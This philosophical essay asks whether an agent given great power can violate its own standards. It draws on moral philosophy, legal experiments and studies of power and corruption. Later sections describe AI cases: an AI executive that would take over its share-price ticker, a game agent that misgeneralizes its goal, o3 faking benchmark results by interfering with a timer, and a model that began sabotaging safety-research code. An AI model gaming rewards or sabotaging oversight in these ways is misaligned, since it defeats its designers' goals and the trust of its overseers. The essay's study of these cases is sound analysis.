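A harder question is whether someone could be wrong in a way that no amount of reflection would reveal to her. The best-known discussion of this is about morality. Expressivists hold that moral judgements express attitudes, such as disapproval, rather than describe moral facts. Simon Blackburn, in his "quasi-realism", tries to show that expressivists can still speak of moral truth and error. When Ana says that she may be wrong about eating meat, a quasi-realist can take her to be worrying that she would change her mind if she were better informed, more consistent or more imaginative.

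In *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007), the philosopher Andy Egan accepts that this explains many of our worries about moral error. He argues that it fails for fundamental errors, which would survive every change that the person holding them regards as an improvement. Ana can think that Ben has made a fundamental error, because she can condemn a view he would never give up. But she can't think that she has made one herself, because on this account a view of hers that would survive every improvement isn't an error. If quasi-realism is right, then, Ana has to conclude that she can't be fundamentally wrong about morality, although other people can.

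Blackburn replied in 2009 that a quasi-realist can reject as complacent the principle that her own stable views are true. On his view, when she admits that even her firmest views may be wrong, she expresses a humility that she approves of. *Gibbardian Humility* (2014) also tries to weaken the objection by considering what kind of vice smugness is. These replies help show how a quasi-realist could be modest, but it is less clear that they explain what she would be wrong about. Philosophers still dispute whether she can coherently believe that she might be fundamentally mistaken.

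The same asymmetry would arise if the steward violated her standards only when she would condemn her act after every change she regards as an improvement. If she would approve of the dam after every such change, she could say that a rival with equally firm views had gone wrong, but not that she had. This is less worrying for a person's own standards than for morality, because it seems natural that something about the person makes those standards her own.

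But her stable approval would show at most what her standards are now. The accusation concerns the standards she held when she built the dam, and she has no final authority over what those were, because people can be sincerely and permanently wrong about what they used to think. A man who leaves a political party after thirty years may remember having had doubts all along, though his old letters contain none. The steward may always believe that a contented yes was all she ever asked for, while a deputy who has kept her letters may know that she asked for more.

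### Experiments with dogs, shoes and text messages

Lon Fuller objected in 1958 to Hart's treatment of the ban on vehicles in a park. He argued that even plain cases depend on the rule's purpose, and gave the example of a working army truck that local patriots wanted to mount in the park as a war memorial. Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, tested how people judge such cases. They ran four studies in Portuguese, mostly with Brazilian volunteers recruited through social media.

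In the first study, 272 people read that a restaurant owner had banned dogs after one annoyed his customers. Each person then judged four of eight cases. Ninety per cent said that a customer broke the rule by bringing in a dog so quiet that people could mistake it for a toy. Only 27 per cent said so of a robot dog, though participants rated it as much more of a nuisance. Forty-eight per cent said that a guide dog broke the rule.

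The second study used four rules and 200 people. One rule banned shoes in a house, to keep the floor clean. A visitor who tries on brand-new shoes indoors breaks the wording of the rule but does no harm to the floor, while one who walks in with muddy bare feet follows the wording but dirties the floor. The researchers estimated how likely people were to see a violation in each kind of case.

| | The act defeats the purpose | The act does not defeat the purpose |
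|---|---|---|
| The act breaks the wording | 93% | 62% |
| The act keeps to the wording | 22% | 4% |

If the steward's rule required a sincere yes and its purpose was to leave decisions with the villagers, she resembles the visitor with muddy feet. Going by these figures, most people would deny that she broke her rule. But the comparison is imperfect, because bare feet are clearly not shoes, whereas it is unclear whether a manufactured yes is consent.

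The third study dealt with unclear cases. In one, Congress bans sending text messages while driving, after a woman typing on her phone has a fatal accident. Felipe then dictates a message by voice and causes a serious crash. The researchers gave 175 people cases from a set of 24. One group judged whether the person broke the rule, another whether he broke its wording, and a third whether he deserved blame. Across the cases, judgements about the rule correlated about as strongly with judgements about blame (0.61) as with those about the wording (0.55). This is a reason for caution about claim (3), because people who feel that the steward let herself down may partly be expressing their own disapproval of the dam.

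The last study returned to clear cases and asked some of its 364 participants a separate question about whether the person was blameworthy. Participants rated their agreement that the rule was broken on a seven-point scale. Those who weren't asked about blame gave harmless breaches of the wording an average of 3.46 and harmful acts that kept to the wording 3.54. Those who were asked gave averages of 4.58 and 3.45. So people who could express blame separately were more willing to say that a harmless act had broken the rule, but they judged harmful acts much as the other group did.

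Struchiner and colleagues offer two explanations. The ordinary idea of a rule may combine its wording with its moral purpose, and asking about blame may lead people to set the moral part aside. Or the idea may concern only the wording, and people may be reluctant to say someone broke a rule when they don't blame him, unless they can say separately that they don't. The researchers didn't establish which explanation is right, or check whether the breaches of wording were as serious as the breaches of purpose. In 2022 Hannikainen and a larger team reported that people in fifteen countries also tended to follow a rule's wording over its purpose, though much more strongly in some countries than in others. Legal experts did so more than laypeople, and so did players in a game who had to coordinate their answers without communicating.

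These results provide some evidence that rules settle cases their makers never considered. The restaurant owner's ban did not mention a dog in a pig costume, but 98 per cent of those who judged that case said it broke the rule. This agreement would not move Kripke's sceptic, who never denied that people agree. But it is what we would expect if training leads people to go on in the same way, as both Kripke's reply and McDowell's require.

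The divided answers are harder to interpret. Nearly half the participants thought that the guide dog broke the rule, but they could answer only yes or no, so nobody could say that the rule left the question open. Some of them may have been mistaken, or they may have understood the ban in two different ways, each of which gives a definite answer. In the third study, the average judgement about a rule against sports in a playground was exactly 4, the middle of the scale. But the answers were about as spread out as they would have been if people had chosen numbers at random, so the participants didn't agree that the case was unclear.

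Participants were also judging someone else's rule, and the researchers had told them its purpose, whereas the purpose of the steward's rule is one of the things in dispute. *Comparative judgement for experimental philosophy* applies a different method to vehicles in the park, in which people see two objects at a time and, in one condition, choose the better example of a vehicle. Researchers could use this method to rank ways of getting someone to say yes, from a fair argument to the device, but a ranking would not show at what point a yes stops being consent.

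To learn whether one person's standards settle a case, researchers would do better to question the same person more than once. They could ask a deputy about the dam in March and again in June, allow him to answer that nothing settles it, and ask separately whether the steward behaved badly. If he were certain in March that she had broken her standards and equally certain in June that she hadn't, and had learned nothing in between, that would be better evidence that her standards don't settle the case than any disagreement between him and his colleagues.

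## How great power takes an agent beyond the cases its values were formed on

A deputy who gives two different answers about the dam may always have been consistent about ordinary bridges. Anyone can meet a case that their standards don't settle, as the flatmates did when they won a hamper. But someone who gains great power is likely to meet many more such cases, because power puts her in conditions unlike those in which she learned her standards.

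### Four things that power changes

Power can remove a condition that a concept presupposes. The steward's device does this to consent, but it can also happen to fair bargaining without any new machine. Suppose a grain merchant's one rule in business is to drive a hard bargain but never cheat. Farmers who dislike her price can sell to someone else. Over the years she buys every other mill within a week's cart ride. She still never cheats, and the farmers still accept her price, but now because their grain would otherwise rot. She learned what a bargain was from deals that either side could refuse, so it is unclear whether she is still bargaining. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes a similar problem in AI. If designers reward a system for people's signs of happiness and penalise it for their signs of distress, the system could score higher by forcing or modifying people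 to show the right signs.

Power also brings choices on a scale the agent has never faced. Suppose an island chief has always refused to sell a sacred grove, even when the money would have bought medicine for ten dying people. Later he governs a whole nation, and selling the grove would save a million. Suppose the grove is worth 500 units to him, and the value he places on saving *n* people is either *n* or 100*n*/(100 + *n*), which levels off as *n* grows. For ten people the formulas give 10 and about 9, so he should keep the grove on both. For a million people they give a million and just under 100, so he should sell on the first and refuse on the second. His past choices fit both formulas, so they don't settle whether he should sell now. A change of scale doesn't always leave a choice unsettled, though. If his rule had been never to sell the grove at any price, he should still refuse.

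In a more extreme example, Stuart Armstrong asks whether we would accept a 1 per cent higher risk of human extinction to avoid outcomes such as a race of willing slaves. Hardly anyone has had to decide how to weigh that risk against such outcomes.

Sometimes power separates things that used to go together, so that pursuing one no longer brings about the other. Suppose a mayor wants to be popular, and for years this makes him a good mayor, because people like him when the buses run on time. Then he buys the city's newspapers and television stations. He can now be popular even when the buses run late, so his wish for popularity no longer gives him a reason to fix them. Armstrong's example is contraception, which let people enjoy sex without having children. Many people now say this was always compatible with what their ancestors valued. Armstrong suspects that we tend to decide afterwards which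 part of an old bundle of values was the true one.

Finally, power can remove the people who used to correct the agent. Suppose a finance official has argued against every request for money for thirty years. She could argue as hard as she liked because the cabinet overruled her when the need was serious. Then she seizes power, dismisses the cabinet and refuses to pay for a hospital. Other people had always limited her thrift, so she never had to decide how much of it was conviction and how much was the role she played in budget arguments. If she had also always believed that nobody should die because there was no hospital, her values would settle the case, and her refusal would violate them even though nobody was left to point it out.

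### Jonas and the reach of action

Hans Jonas thought that technology had taken ethics as a whole beyond the cases it was made for. In his 1972 lecture *Technology and Responsibility*, published in 1973, he listed three assumptions he believed all earlier ethics had shared: that human nature and the natural world were fixed in their main features, that people could therefore work out what was good for human beings, and that human action, and therefore responsibility, was limited in range.

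On these assumptions, people could judge an act by what it did to those nearby. They had a duty to keep their word to a neighbour and not steal from him, and they needed no science to know how to be honest. A fisherman didn't have to ask whether he was emptying the sea, because he couldn't. Jonas thought that even with modern technology, the old rules of justice, charity and honesty still hold in everyday dealings, but that people now also act collectively, on a scale and with consequences that those rules cannot cover.

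One of Jonas's examples was the control of behaviour by drugs or by electrical stimulation of the brain. Doctors might first use these methods to relieve patients' suffering, and society might later use them to manage difficult people. He asked whether schools should give children drugs to make them eager to learn, instead of appealing to the children's own motives. The steward's device is an extreme version of this kind of control.

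Jonas concluded that such power calls for new duties, above all to act only in ways compatible with genuine human life continuing on earth. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, he defended his rule that gloomy forecasts should outweigh hopeful ones. He argued that evolution moves in small steps and can survive many mistakes, whereas technological projects are large and fast, and become harder to correct once they gather momentum. Someone who gambles on such a project also stakes what belongs to other people. Jonas allowed that a statesman might risk a great deal to avert a terrible evil, but not to improve a life that was already tolerable, and that nobody may ever stake the existence or essential nature of humanity. By this reasoning, the steward has a better case for using the device to stop villagers drowning than for using it to make comfortable villagers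 happier. Even the better case might fail if being able to refuse is part of what makes a human life genuine.

Jonas's claim about all earlier ethics is too sweeping. Long before modern technology, generals could wipe out a city and all the descendants its people would have had, and moralists condemned them for that. But he only needs the weaker claim that most people learned their standards from acts with nearby, short-term effects, which is plausible.

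The implications of his argument for the steward's own standards are less clear. If the duties are new, a ruler who has never accepted them doesn't violate her own standards by breaching them. But Jonas also thought that people recognise evils more easily than goods, and often discover what they value only by imagining its loss. A woman who has never thought about privacy may find out that she cares about it when she imagines a camera in her bedroom. If the steward would have recoiled from a description of villagers who could no longer remember why they minded the dam, that would be evidence of what she values, as is her answer to the folk tale about the king's wizard. It would not be conclusive, since people have also recoiled from vaccination.

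Claremont Review of Books' *technology philosophy and faith* quotes Jonas's remark that people prophesy doom to avert it, so it would be unjust to mock them afterwards because things turned out well. This is fair to the prophets, but forecasts meant to prevent what they predict are hard to test. For example, a steward who destroys the device out of fear will never learn whether her fear was justified.

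### What people can do and what they can imagine

Günther Anders, another German philosopher of Jonas's generation, argued in *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956) that our power to make things had outgrown our ability to picture or feel their consequences. He was writing with nuclear weapons in mind. A man may be unable to kill a prisoner in front of him because he sees clearly what it would mean. But if he releases a bomb over a city, he causes a hundred thousand deaths that he cannot picture. Anders later called the people of the nuclear age "inverted utopians" because they cannot imagine the world they are producing, whereas ordinary utopians imagine a world they are unable to produce.

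This distance is easy to confuse with a missing verdict. The bomber's standards may clearly forbid him to kill civilians, but the verdict doesn't move him as it would if he could see their faces. If he kills them, he violates his standards, and Anders helps explain how he could do it without feeling that he had. The same may be true of a steward who changes the wishes of ten thousand people from her study, though she would never have changed one villager's wishes while sitting in his kitchen.

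Anders wanted people to deliberately stretch their imaginations until they could picture what they had the power to do. That would help the bomber. It might also help the island chief, who cannot have weighed a million lives properly if he has never pictured more than a few dozen. But his values may not settle how many lives the grove is worth. In that case, picturing the lives more vividly would help him form a view, though it wouldn't show that he already held it.

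### When a goal splinters

Armstrong's account of value splintering describes more exactly how a goal can fail when the things it relied on stop occurring together. He treats a model of the world as a set of features, a probability distribution that connects them, and a range of environments in which the model works. A simple model of gases, for example, lets an engineer predict pressure from temperature, volume and the amount of gas. A better model might add a feature that distinguishes one gas from another, to separate situations that the old model treated as identical.

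A reward is a function that gives each situation a score based on its features. When an agent moves to a better model, it needs a new reward stated in the new features. Let R be the old reward, and let *q*(*e*) be the old description of a situation *e*. A new reward R\* preserves the old one if

R\*(*e*) = R(*q*(*e*))

for every situation that the old model could describe. Many different rewards can usually pass this test. Armstrong says that the reward has splintered if several *natural* candidates pass it but disagree about situations that only the new model includes. He needs the word "natural" to exclude candidates as contrived as quus.

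His AI chief executive shows how this works. The designers train it on examples of good and bad decisions and reward it according to the share price on a ticker. At first it can raise the price only by improving the company. Let *p* be the price on the ticker and *w* what a share is really worth. If *p* and *w* are equal in every training case, then the reward

α*p* + (1 − α)*w*

fits all of them for any α from 0 to 1. An agent with α = 1 cares only about the ticker, and one with α = 0 cares only about the company. Now suppose the system becomes able to control the ticker. The numbers below are invented.

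| | Price shown (*p*) | Real worth (*w*) | Score if α = 1 | Score if α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad year in training | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Good year in training | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Later: run the company well | 130 | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| Later: take over the ticker | 1,000 | 60 | 1,000 | 60 |

Taking over the ticker scores 60 + 940α, which is more than 130 when α is above about 0.074. An executive that gave the ticker just a tenth of the weight would therefore take it over, even if it had run the company faultlessly for years.

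If the system cared only about the ticker from the start, taking it over neither changes nor violates the system's goal, though the designers' goal has failed. Armstrong says the takeover is then a perfectly correct extension of the system's reward. If instead nothing about the system settles what α is, its goal does not settle whether taking over the ticker is correct, and the case is much more like the steward's.

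The AI chief executive illustrates Stuart Armstrong's distinction between unexpressed and underdefined preferences. If the executive asked its shareholders whether they wanted a valuable company or a large number on a screen, they could answer at once, because they already had the preference and the designers had merely failed to convey it. In the story of the brain-tissue teddies, the executive lets the share price fall to zero but gives the shareholders the only teddies in existence. The teddies are good listeners, and owning one brings prestige. Armstrong thinks that comparing these benefits with the lost money is unexpected but manageable. It is harder to decide whether creating the teddies was right, and asking the shareholders may not help, because they may have no preference about it.

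He still describes our values in such cases as underdefined rather than undefined. People's answers may depend on which analogy they think of first, but they rarely conclude that hacking the ticker is right. This agrees with the view that unsettled values can still rule out some acts.

Armstrong finds the same problem in the U.S. Constitution. When southern states began to leave the Union in 1860, President Buchanan held that secession was illegal but that the federal government could not prevent it. Lincoln claimed war powers to prevent it. Armstrong thinks the Constitution had not settled the question, because it had never come up, and that each man extended the precedents in a different direction.

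An old concept sometimes has one successor and sometimes several. In Filan's interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong says that our old idea of temperature has at least two, the physicist's quantity and how warm something feels. He also describes a program that learns to sort images of two zeros, one above the other, from images of two ones. A person sees two features there, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the program could sort the images just as well by the upper left curve of one zero, or by hundreds of other details. To sort an image of a zero above a one, it would need information about whether the top or the bottom digit counts, and it would need different information to sort digits with mismatched halves.

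The new cases help determine which distinctions matter, so it would be unfair to blame the steward for failing, years before the device arrived, to distinguish two kinds of "yes". That doesn't excuse her for ignoring the distinction afterwards.

### Whether human values fail in the same way

Many machine-learning systems often fail on cases unlike their training data. In 2018 Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, suggested that human values might be unreliable for the same reason. If AI gave people great power very quickly, he wrote, their moral development might not keep up. Their values might then no longer apply, or might give essentially random answers.

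One of his examples is a computer game in which a player discovers that seemingly sentient creatures have evolved by accident. He asks whether the player may switch it off. He then asks whether it matters if the player saves the game first, saves it with no intention of resuming it, or has an identical copy running on the same machine. When an animal or person dies, a particular individual is gone and cannot be restored, so we have never needed feelings about killing that distinguish these cases. Leaving the game on forever may not be the safe choice either, because it could use up resources that would do more good elsewhere.

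A commenter replied with a question close to the puzzle about the steward. If someone's values rank two utterly alien situations at random, by what standard is the ranking wrong? He expected his own values to leave him indifferent between such situations. Dai said he had no definitive answer, but argued that values people learned in childhood, or can support with good reasons, seem less arbitrary than a value someone acquired because a cosmic ray struck their brain, and that a random extension of one's values is more like the cosmic ray case.

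This is a good reason not to treat the random answer as what the person really values, but not yet a reason to say that acting on it violates her values. It violates them only if her old values exclude what she does, or if she holds some further standard, such as a duty to notice when a case is unfamiliar.

Another, more hopeful reply to Dai was that people can reason explicitly about strange cases and notice that they are strange, and that such reasoning has worked well far outside the conditions in which humans evolved. Dai accepted that reasoning and gut feeling can each catch the other's mistakes, but pointed out that they can also go wrong together, especially when someone wants a particular conclusion.

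He also raised the problem that seems to me most important for rulers. An AI that tries to find out what people most want may in effect be searching for cases where their values lead them to the wrong judgment. A powerful person can do this to herself. A farmer meets whatever unfamiliar cases the weather brings, but the steward can consider fifty uses of the device and pick whichever seems best. If her standards are right about forty-eight of them but rate the other two far too highly, she will pick one of those two. So standards that would work well in a randomly chosen new situation may work badly in one that their holder has selected.

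### The agent that ran past the coin

The video-game agent that kept going right when the coin was elsewhere is a clear case of training that did not settle an agent's goal. Langosco and colleagues had described this failure in 2022, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using the same game, CoinRun. They rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, but an agent trying only to go right would have earned the same rewards in training, so training did not favour one goal over the other. The agent still dealt skilfully with obstacles and monsters when it ran past a misplaced coin, so it had not become incompetent.

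In another game, agents needed keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening the chests. Keys were scarce during training, so it always made sense to collect them. When Langosco and colleagues made keys plentiful, the agents kept collecting far more than they could use, as if they valued a means for its own sake. Marklund and colleagues (2026) have since studied this confusion mathematically and found a simple environment in which a reward that treats means even slightly as ends produces very bad results. The mayor who buys newspapers to stay popular has made a similar mistake if he originally wanted popularity only so that he could run the city well.

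The CoinRun agent betrayed its goal only if that goal was to reach the coin, as its designers wanted. If its goal was whatever it was disposed to pursue, then its goal was to go right, and it succeeded. The training data can leave open which of these an agent will pursue, even when the trained agent's disposition is settled. Once training had finished, the agent's network was fixed, and it was disposed to run past a misplaced coin whether or not anyone ever moved one. In the same way, a steward might always have been disposed to accept a manufactured yes, although no one could have known this from her record.

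The CoinRun agent also may not have had any standards to violate. It had no way to regard anything it did as a mistake, whereas the father who prized privacy could recognise, on reflection, that he had been wrong to read his daughter's diary. So the experiment is good evidence that success on familiar cases can hide which goal an agent has acquired, but weak evidence about whether an agent can violate its own standards.

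Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better if the coin was in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels. In 2025, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, showed that to prevent the failure, it also helps to concentrate training on the levels where an agent falls furthest short of what it could have achieved, because those levels tend to separate the intended goal from its substitutes. This works only if the designers can produce those levels, and nobody could have trained the steward on manufactured agreement before anyone had thought of that tactic.

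The question of whether an agent has broken its own standards is less hypothetical for language models, because they can comment on what they have done. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes cheated on programming tasks. When asked to write a faster program, it returned the answer that the scoring software had already computed and interfered with the timer. METR then asked it ten times whether such a strategy followed the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. The model could evidently tell what the user wanted. But an agent can know that it is breaking someone else's standard without holding that standard itself, as a smuggler can when he breaks the law.

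Later in 2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, reported that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging code meant for safety research. When its instructions during training said that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. One explanation is that a model that cheats against instructions learns to act like a rule-breaker, while a model that has permission learns only how to cheat. If that is right, the model had something like a standard that it could break. The results also fit a simpler explanation that does not require the model to hold any standard of its own. Training may have strengthened whatever behaviour usually accompanies forbidden cheating in the texts the model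 had learned from.

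## Four models of moral failure under power, and the evidence for each

When a language model cheats, its behaviour alone does not show whether it broke its own standards. The same can be true of a ruler. Suppose the steward uses the device once, to get her dam, and five years later she is using it to fill her barns. The valley people agree that she has become a tyrant, but they also remember the twenty years when she went home if a village refused. There are at least four possible explanations for the change.

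According to the breach model, she knew from the start that a manufactured yes was not consent, but she wanted the mill that the dam would power, and she gave in. According to the revelation model, she had never cared about consent. She had asked the villages because she had no way to make them obey, and the device let her stop pretending.

On the change model, she did care, but power changed her. People stopped arguing with her, she came to see the villagers as children, and after a few years she sincerely thought their refusals deserved no respect. On the gap model, her standards did not settle what to do about the device, so something else determined her choice. Often that is self-interest, such as her share in the mill, but it could also be fear of the next flood or the advice of a flattering clerk.

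### What each model predicts

| Model | Guilt and concealment | What forecasts her later conduct | Safeguard that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | She feels guilty and hides the act, even from friends | How she handled strong temptations | Commitment in advance |
| Revelation | She feels no guilt and hides the act only from people who could stop her | How she behaved when nobody could stop her | Selection |
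| Change | She feels guilty at first, then less and less | Her earlier character, but only for a while | Limited terms |
| Gap | She feels uneasy, if anything, and is vague about her reasons | How she handled earlier cases that were new to her | Rules for new cases |

The steward told nobody in the valley about the device because she expected them to object. She would have expected that on any of the four models, so her secrecy does little to distinguish between them. Her diary would be more useful, since she has no need to lie in it about what she did. If she wrote "I have done a terrible thing" on the night she first used the device, that would fit the breach model. An entry about the price of flour would fit the revelation model or the gap model, and her earlier diaries might show which.

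The safeguards also differ in when they have to work. If the steward is likely to give in to temptation, she can lock the device away and give her deputies the key while she still wants them to have it. If she had never cared about consent, she would not hand over the key, and the valley would have needed a different steward. Limited terms help if power corrupts slowly, but she needs only one night to change a village. She could hardly have promised not to use the device before anyone had thought of one, but she could have promised to ask her deputies before using any power that no steward had held before, which would cover the device.

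A rule for new cases is itself a commitment made in advance, so it works only if the ruler keeps her commitments. The choice of ruler therefore matters on the gap model too, though the electors would look for someone who notices new cases and asks about them. They could learn little about that ability from a spotless record on ordinary bridges.

### Why conduct alone cannot decide

A formula from an experiment on leaders helps to show how close the four models are. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), suppose that a leader chooses how much to take, *x*, and gets a satisfaction of

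U(*x*) = *L* + *lx* − *c*(*p*) · max(*x* − *n*, 0)

Here *L* is what the leader starts with and *l* is the gain from each unit taken. The social norm allows the leader to take at most *n* units, and each unit beyond that causes discomfort *c*(*p*), which depends on the leader's power *p*. The leader feels no discomfort up to *n*, and takes more than *n* only if *l* is greater than *c*(*p*).

Suppose the steward can take up to 20 sacks from a granary, each worth 1 to her. The norm allows her 5, and each extra sack causes her 2 units of discomfort, so she takes 5. Then she gains power and takes all 20. On the breach model, the norm is still 5 and she knows it, but her discomfort has fallen to half a unit per extra sack. On the revelation model, her discomfort was always half a unit, and only the guards had kept her to 5. On the change model, she now believes that a steward is entitled to 20.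 On the gap model, nothing settled whether the limit for a granary under her sole control was 5 or 20, and she acted on the figure she preferred.

Bendahan and colleagues assume that power lowers *c*, which amounts to the breach model. But an experimenter who counted only the sacks could not tell the four models apart. The experimenter would also have to find out what the leader thinks the limit is, preferably by asking her when she has nothing to gain from the answer.

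### Experiments that hand out power at random

Another problem with records of real leaders is that corrupt people may seek power in the first place. Bendahan and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing leaders at random. Each leader divided real money between himself and his followers, who could not refuse. Every 5 units he gained cost his followers 6, so taking more for himself reduced the group's total. The researchers varied his power by changing how many followers he had and how many ways he could divide the money.

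In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders took more at the group's expense when they had more followers and when they had more options. The second study, with 240 participants, followed leaders over repeated decisions. The participants had helped establish what a responsible leader should do, and the leaders knew the result. Leaders with both high power and high testosterone were the most corrupt. Leaders who scored higher on a personality measure of honesty took less at first, but power still corrupted them.

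This is the best laboratory evidence for the breach model, because leaders broke a norm that people in their position had endorsed and that the researchers had just told them about. It also counts against relying on selection, at least when electors choose leaders for their honesty and expect it to last. But it does not exclude the change model. A leader may endorse a norm before he has power and stop believing in it once he has power, and we cannot tell from the amounts he takes when he stopped.

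In *Does power corrupt the mind?* (2019), Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues used the same payments and added a test of moral reasoning. They told business students how much power they would have as leaders, gave them three moral dilemmas, and then asked them to divide the money. The test measured how much weight people gave to principles such as justice and the common good, rather than to personal gain, approval or existing rules. After exclusions, the analysis covered 149 leaders.

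Leaders with three followers gave less weight to principles than leaders with one, by between 6 and 7 points on a scale where the average was 39, but they did not take more money. Leaders with an extra option were more likely to take money at their followers' expense, but they did not give less weight to principles. The share who took money was 25 per cent (19 of 76) among leaders with three options and 51 per cent (37 of 73) among those with four. The fourth option was also by far the most profitable, so these leaders had more temptation as well as more discretion. The effect of the extra option was no longer statistically significant when the researchers added back 14 leaders whom they had left out because their sessions were too small to keep them anonymous.

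The change model predicts this shift in reasoning, which appeared within minutes, but a student who gives less weight to principles for half an hour has not necessarily changed his values. Mead et al. (2018) similarly report that power over a group task increased feelings of entitlement in people with high testosterone. This increase statistically explained why the same people said they were more willing to misuse their position, for example by taking fringe benefits as extra pay. They only said what they would do, whereas Bendahan's leaders took actual money.

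The psychologist Dacher Keltner combines the change model with an optimistic view of how people gain power. According to the summary of his work in Dorf on Law's *Avoiding the Perils of Power* (2016), groups tend to give power to considerate people, who become more self-regarding once they have it. If he is right, a valley that chose its steward for her decency made a good choice, but one that would not have protected it for long.

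### Whether power reveals character

The revelation model is popular with people who admire a particular leader. Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* (2017) opens with Michelle Obama telling a convention that being president reveals who you are. The Star Tribune makes the same argument using two lawyers who became president. As a young lawyer, Richard Nixon admitted to acting without his client's authority, and he later disgraced the presidency. Abraham Lincoln withdrew from a Senate race so that a split vote would not elect a corrupt candidate, and as president he spent hours each week listening to ordinary citizens.

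Stories like these are easy to find once we know how a career ended. Many young lawyers have cut corners and later held office honourably, but nobody goes back to look for their early lapses. A fair test has to measure character before people take office.

DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, studied 173 working adults and 102 undergraduates. They scored people on "moral identity", meaning how important traits such as caring, fairness and generosity were to their sense of themselves. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts*, some of the undergraduates then wrote about a time when they had felt powerful, and others about an ordinary day. Each student could take up to ten points from a pool of 500 that they believed they shared with others. More points meant a better chance of winning $100, but if people took too many, the pool would empty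 and nobody would win.

| | Low moral identity | High moral identity |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote about an ordinary day | about 6.5 points | about 6.5 points |
| Wrote about having power | 7.5 points | about 5.5 points |

So moral identity made a difference only when people felt powerful, of about two points. Among the adults with low moral identity scores, assertive people were more likely than passive ones to say they had cheated their employer in the past week, while among those with high scores, assertive people were less likely to.

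These results favour the revelation model over a simple claim that power corrupts. But the participants only recalled having power, and Giurge and colleagues point out that this task may hint at how the experimenter expects them to behave. A person who has just said that fairness is central to who she is, then recalled being in charge, may feel that she ought to behave fairly. Bendahan's leaders had real power over real money, and honesty gave them no such protection. The two studies also measured different traits, so neither refutes the other.

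DeCelles and colleagues found that feeling powerful made people with a strong moral identity more aware of the moral side of a situation, and people with a weak one less aware of it. This fits the gap model better than the revelation model, because it suggests that power affects whether a person notices a moral question at all. The steward first went wrong by failing to notice one, when she told her clerk that the device was a better way of explaining things.

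*Power, Moral Clarity, and Punishment in the Workplace* (2015) argues that power also strengthens people's sense of "moral clarity", so that they see less ambiguity in whether behaviour is right or wrong. The paper studies how managers judge other people's misconduct, and nobody has shown that the effect extends to how rulers judge their own new powers. If it does, a steward would feel least doubt where her standards had become least clear, so she would see nothing to confess or hide.

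### Using doubt as an excuse

The gap model depends on evidence that people act more selfishly when something is unclear. *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) reports the best-known experiment. One person, whom economists call the dictator, chose between two payments, and another person had to accept the result. The dollar amounts depended on which of two equally likely states applied.

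| | State 1: dictator, receiver | State 2: dictator, receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Action A | 6, 1 | 6, 5 |
| Action B | 5, 5 | 5, 1 |

*Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) reports that 74 per cent of dictators who knew they were in state 1 gave up a dollar so that the receiver would get four more. Other dictators did not know the state but could find out for free by clicking a button. Forty-four per cent did not click, and 86 per cent of those chose A, the option that paid them the extra dollar. Of those who clicked and learned they were in state 1, only 25 per cent chose A. It seems that many people are fair when they know how their choice affects the other person, but would prefer not to know.

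The original study had only a few dozen dictators, but later work supports it. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed the finding in a double-blind experiment. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 56 treatment effects from 6,531 participants. Forty per cent avoided information they could easily have had, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when they were given it. In experiments by Serra-Garcia and Szech (2019), people on average paid to leave an envelope closed when its contents bore on a moral choice, though most paid to open it when the contents did not.

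*Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reviews the studies that used the original game. In 14 of them, 1,492 of 3,332 people (45 per cent) stayed ignorant, almost exactly the original figure. But the rate ranged from 16 to 73 per cent, and small changes in presentation made a large difference. In one experiment, ignorance fell sharply when people had to choose actively whether to look, and fell further when the information appeared unless they declined it. Some studies, including one in Norway, found no effect. Some people who stay ignorant are also not paying attention.

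The main weakness of this evidence for the steward's case is that the dictators lacked a fact and she did not. Spiekermann separates doubt about the facts of an action from doubt about which norm applies, and describes two experiments on doubt about norms.

In an experiment James Konow published in 2000, pairs of people each stuffed ten envelopes. The experimenter credited them at different rates and told them that the rates were arbitrary. For example, one might earn 70 cents an envelope and the other 30, making a pot of $10. The better-paid person then divided the pot. Since they had done equal work, an equal split seems fair, but the better-paid person could tell himself that he had earned $7 of it. On average, the better-paid person kept 59 per cent.

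Konow then unexpectedly asked the dictators to divide another pot between two strangers whose credits matched their own pair's. The dictators would get none of this money, but they still gave more on average to the stranger with the higher rate. After Konow excluded people whose choices did not fit the theory, 39 per cent of the rest showed this bias. People who had only ever divided money between strangers split it equally.

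This is the kind of measurement that the granary example called for, because it shows what people think the limit is when they have no stake. The dictators who kept extra but treated the strangers equally fit the breach model, since they knew what was fair. The 39 per cent had apparently persuaded themselves that the arbitrary rates mattered. (Spiekermann mentions another possibility, that they identified with the stranger who was in their position.)

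The 39 per cent is weak evidence for the gap model, because the people with nothing at stake agreed on the answer. Their agreement suggests that the norm did settle the case and that self-interest made it look open. If so, the dictators misjudged what the norm required, much as the father who prized privacy misjudged what privacy required, except that they had a motive. So a ruler who says that her standards did not settle a case may be reporting a gap or inventing one, and she may be unable to tell which.

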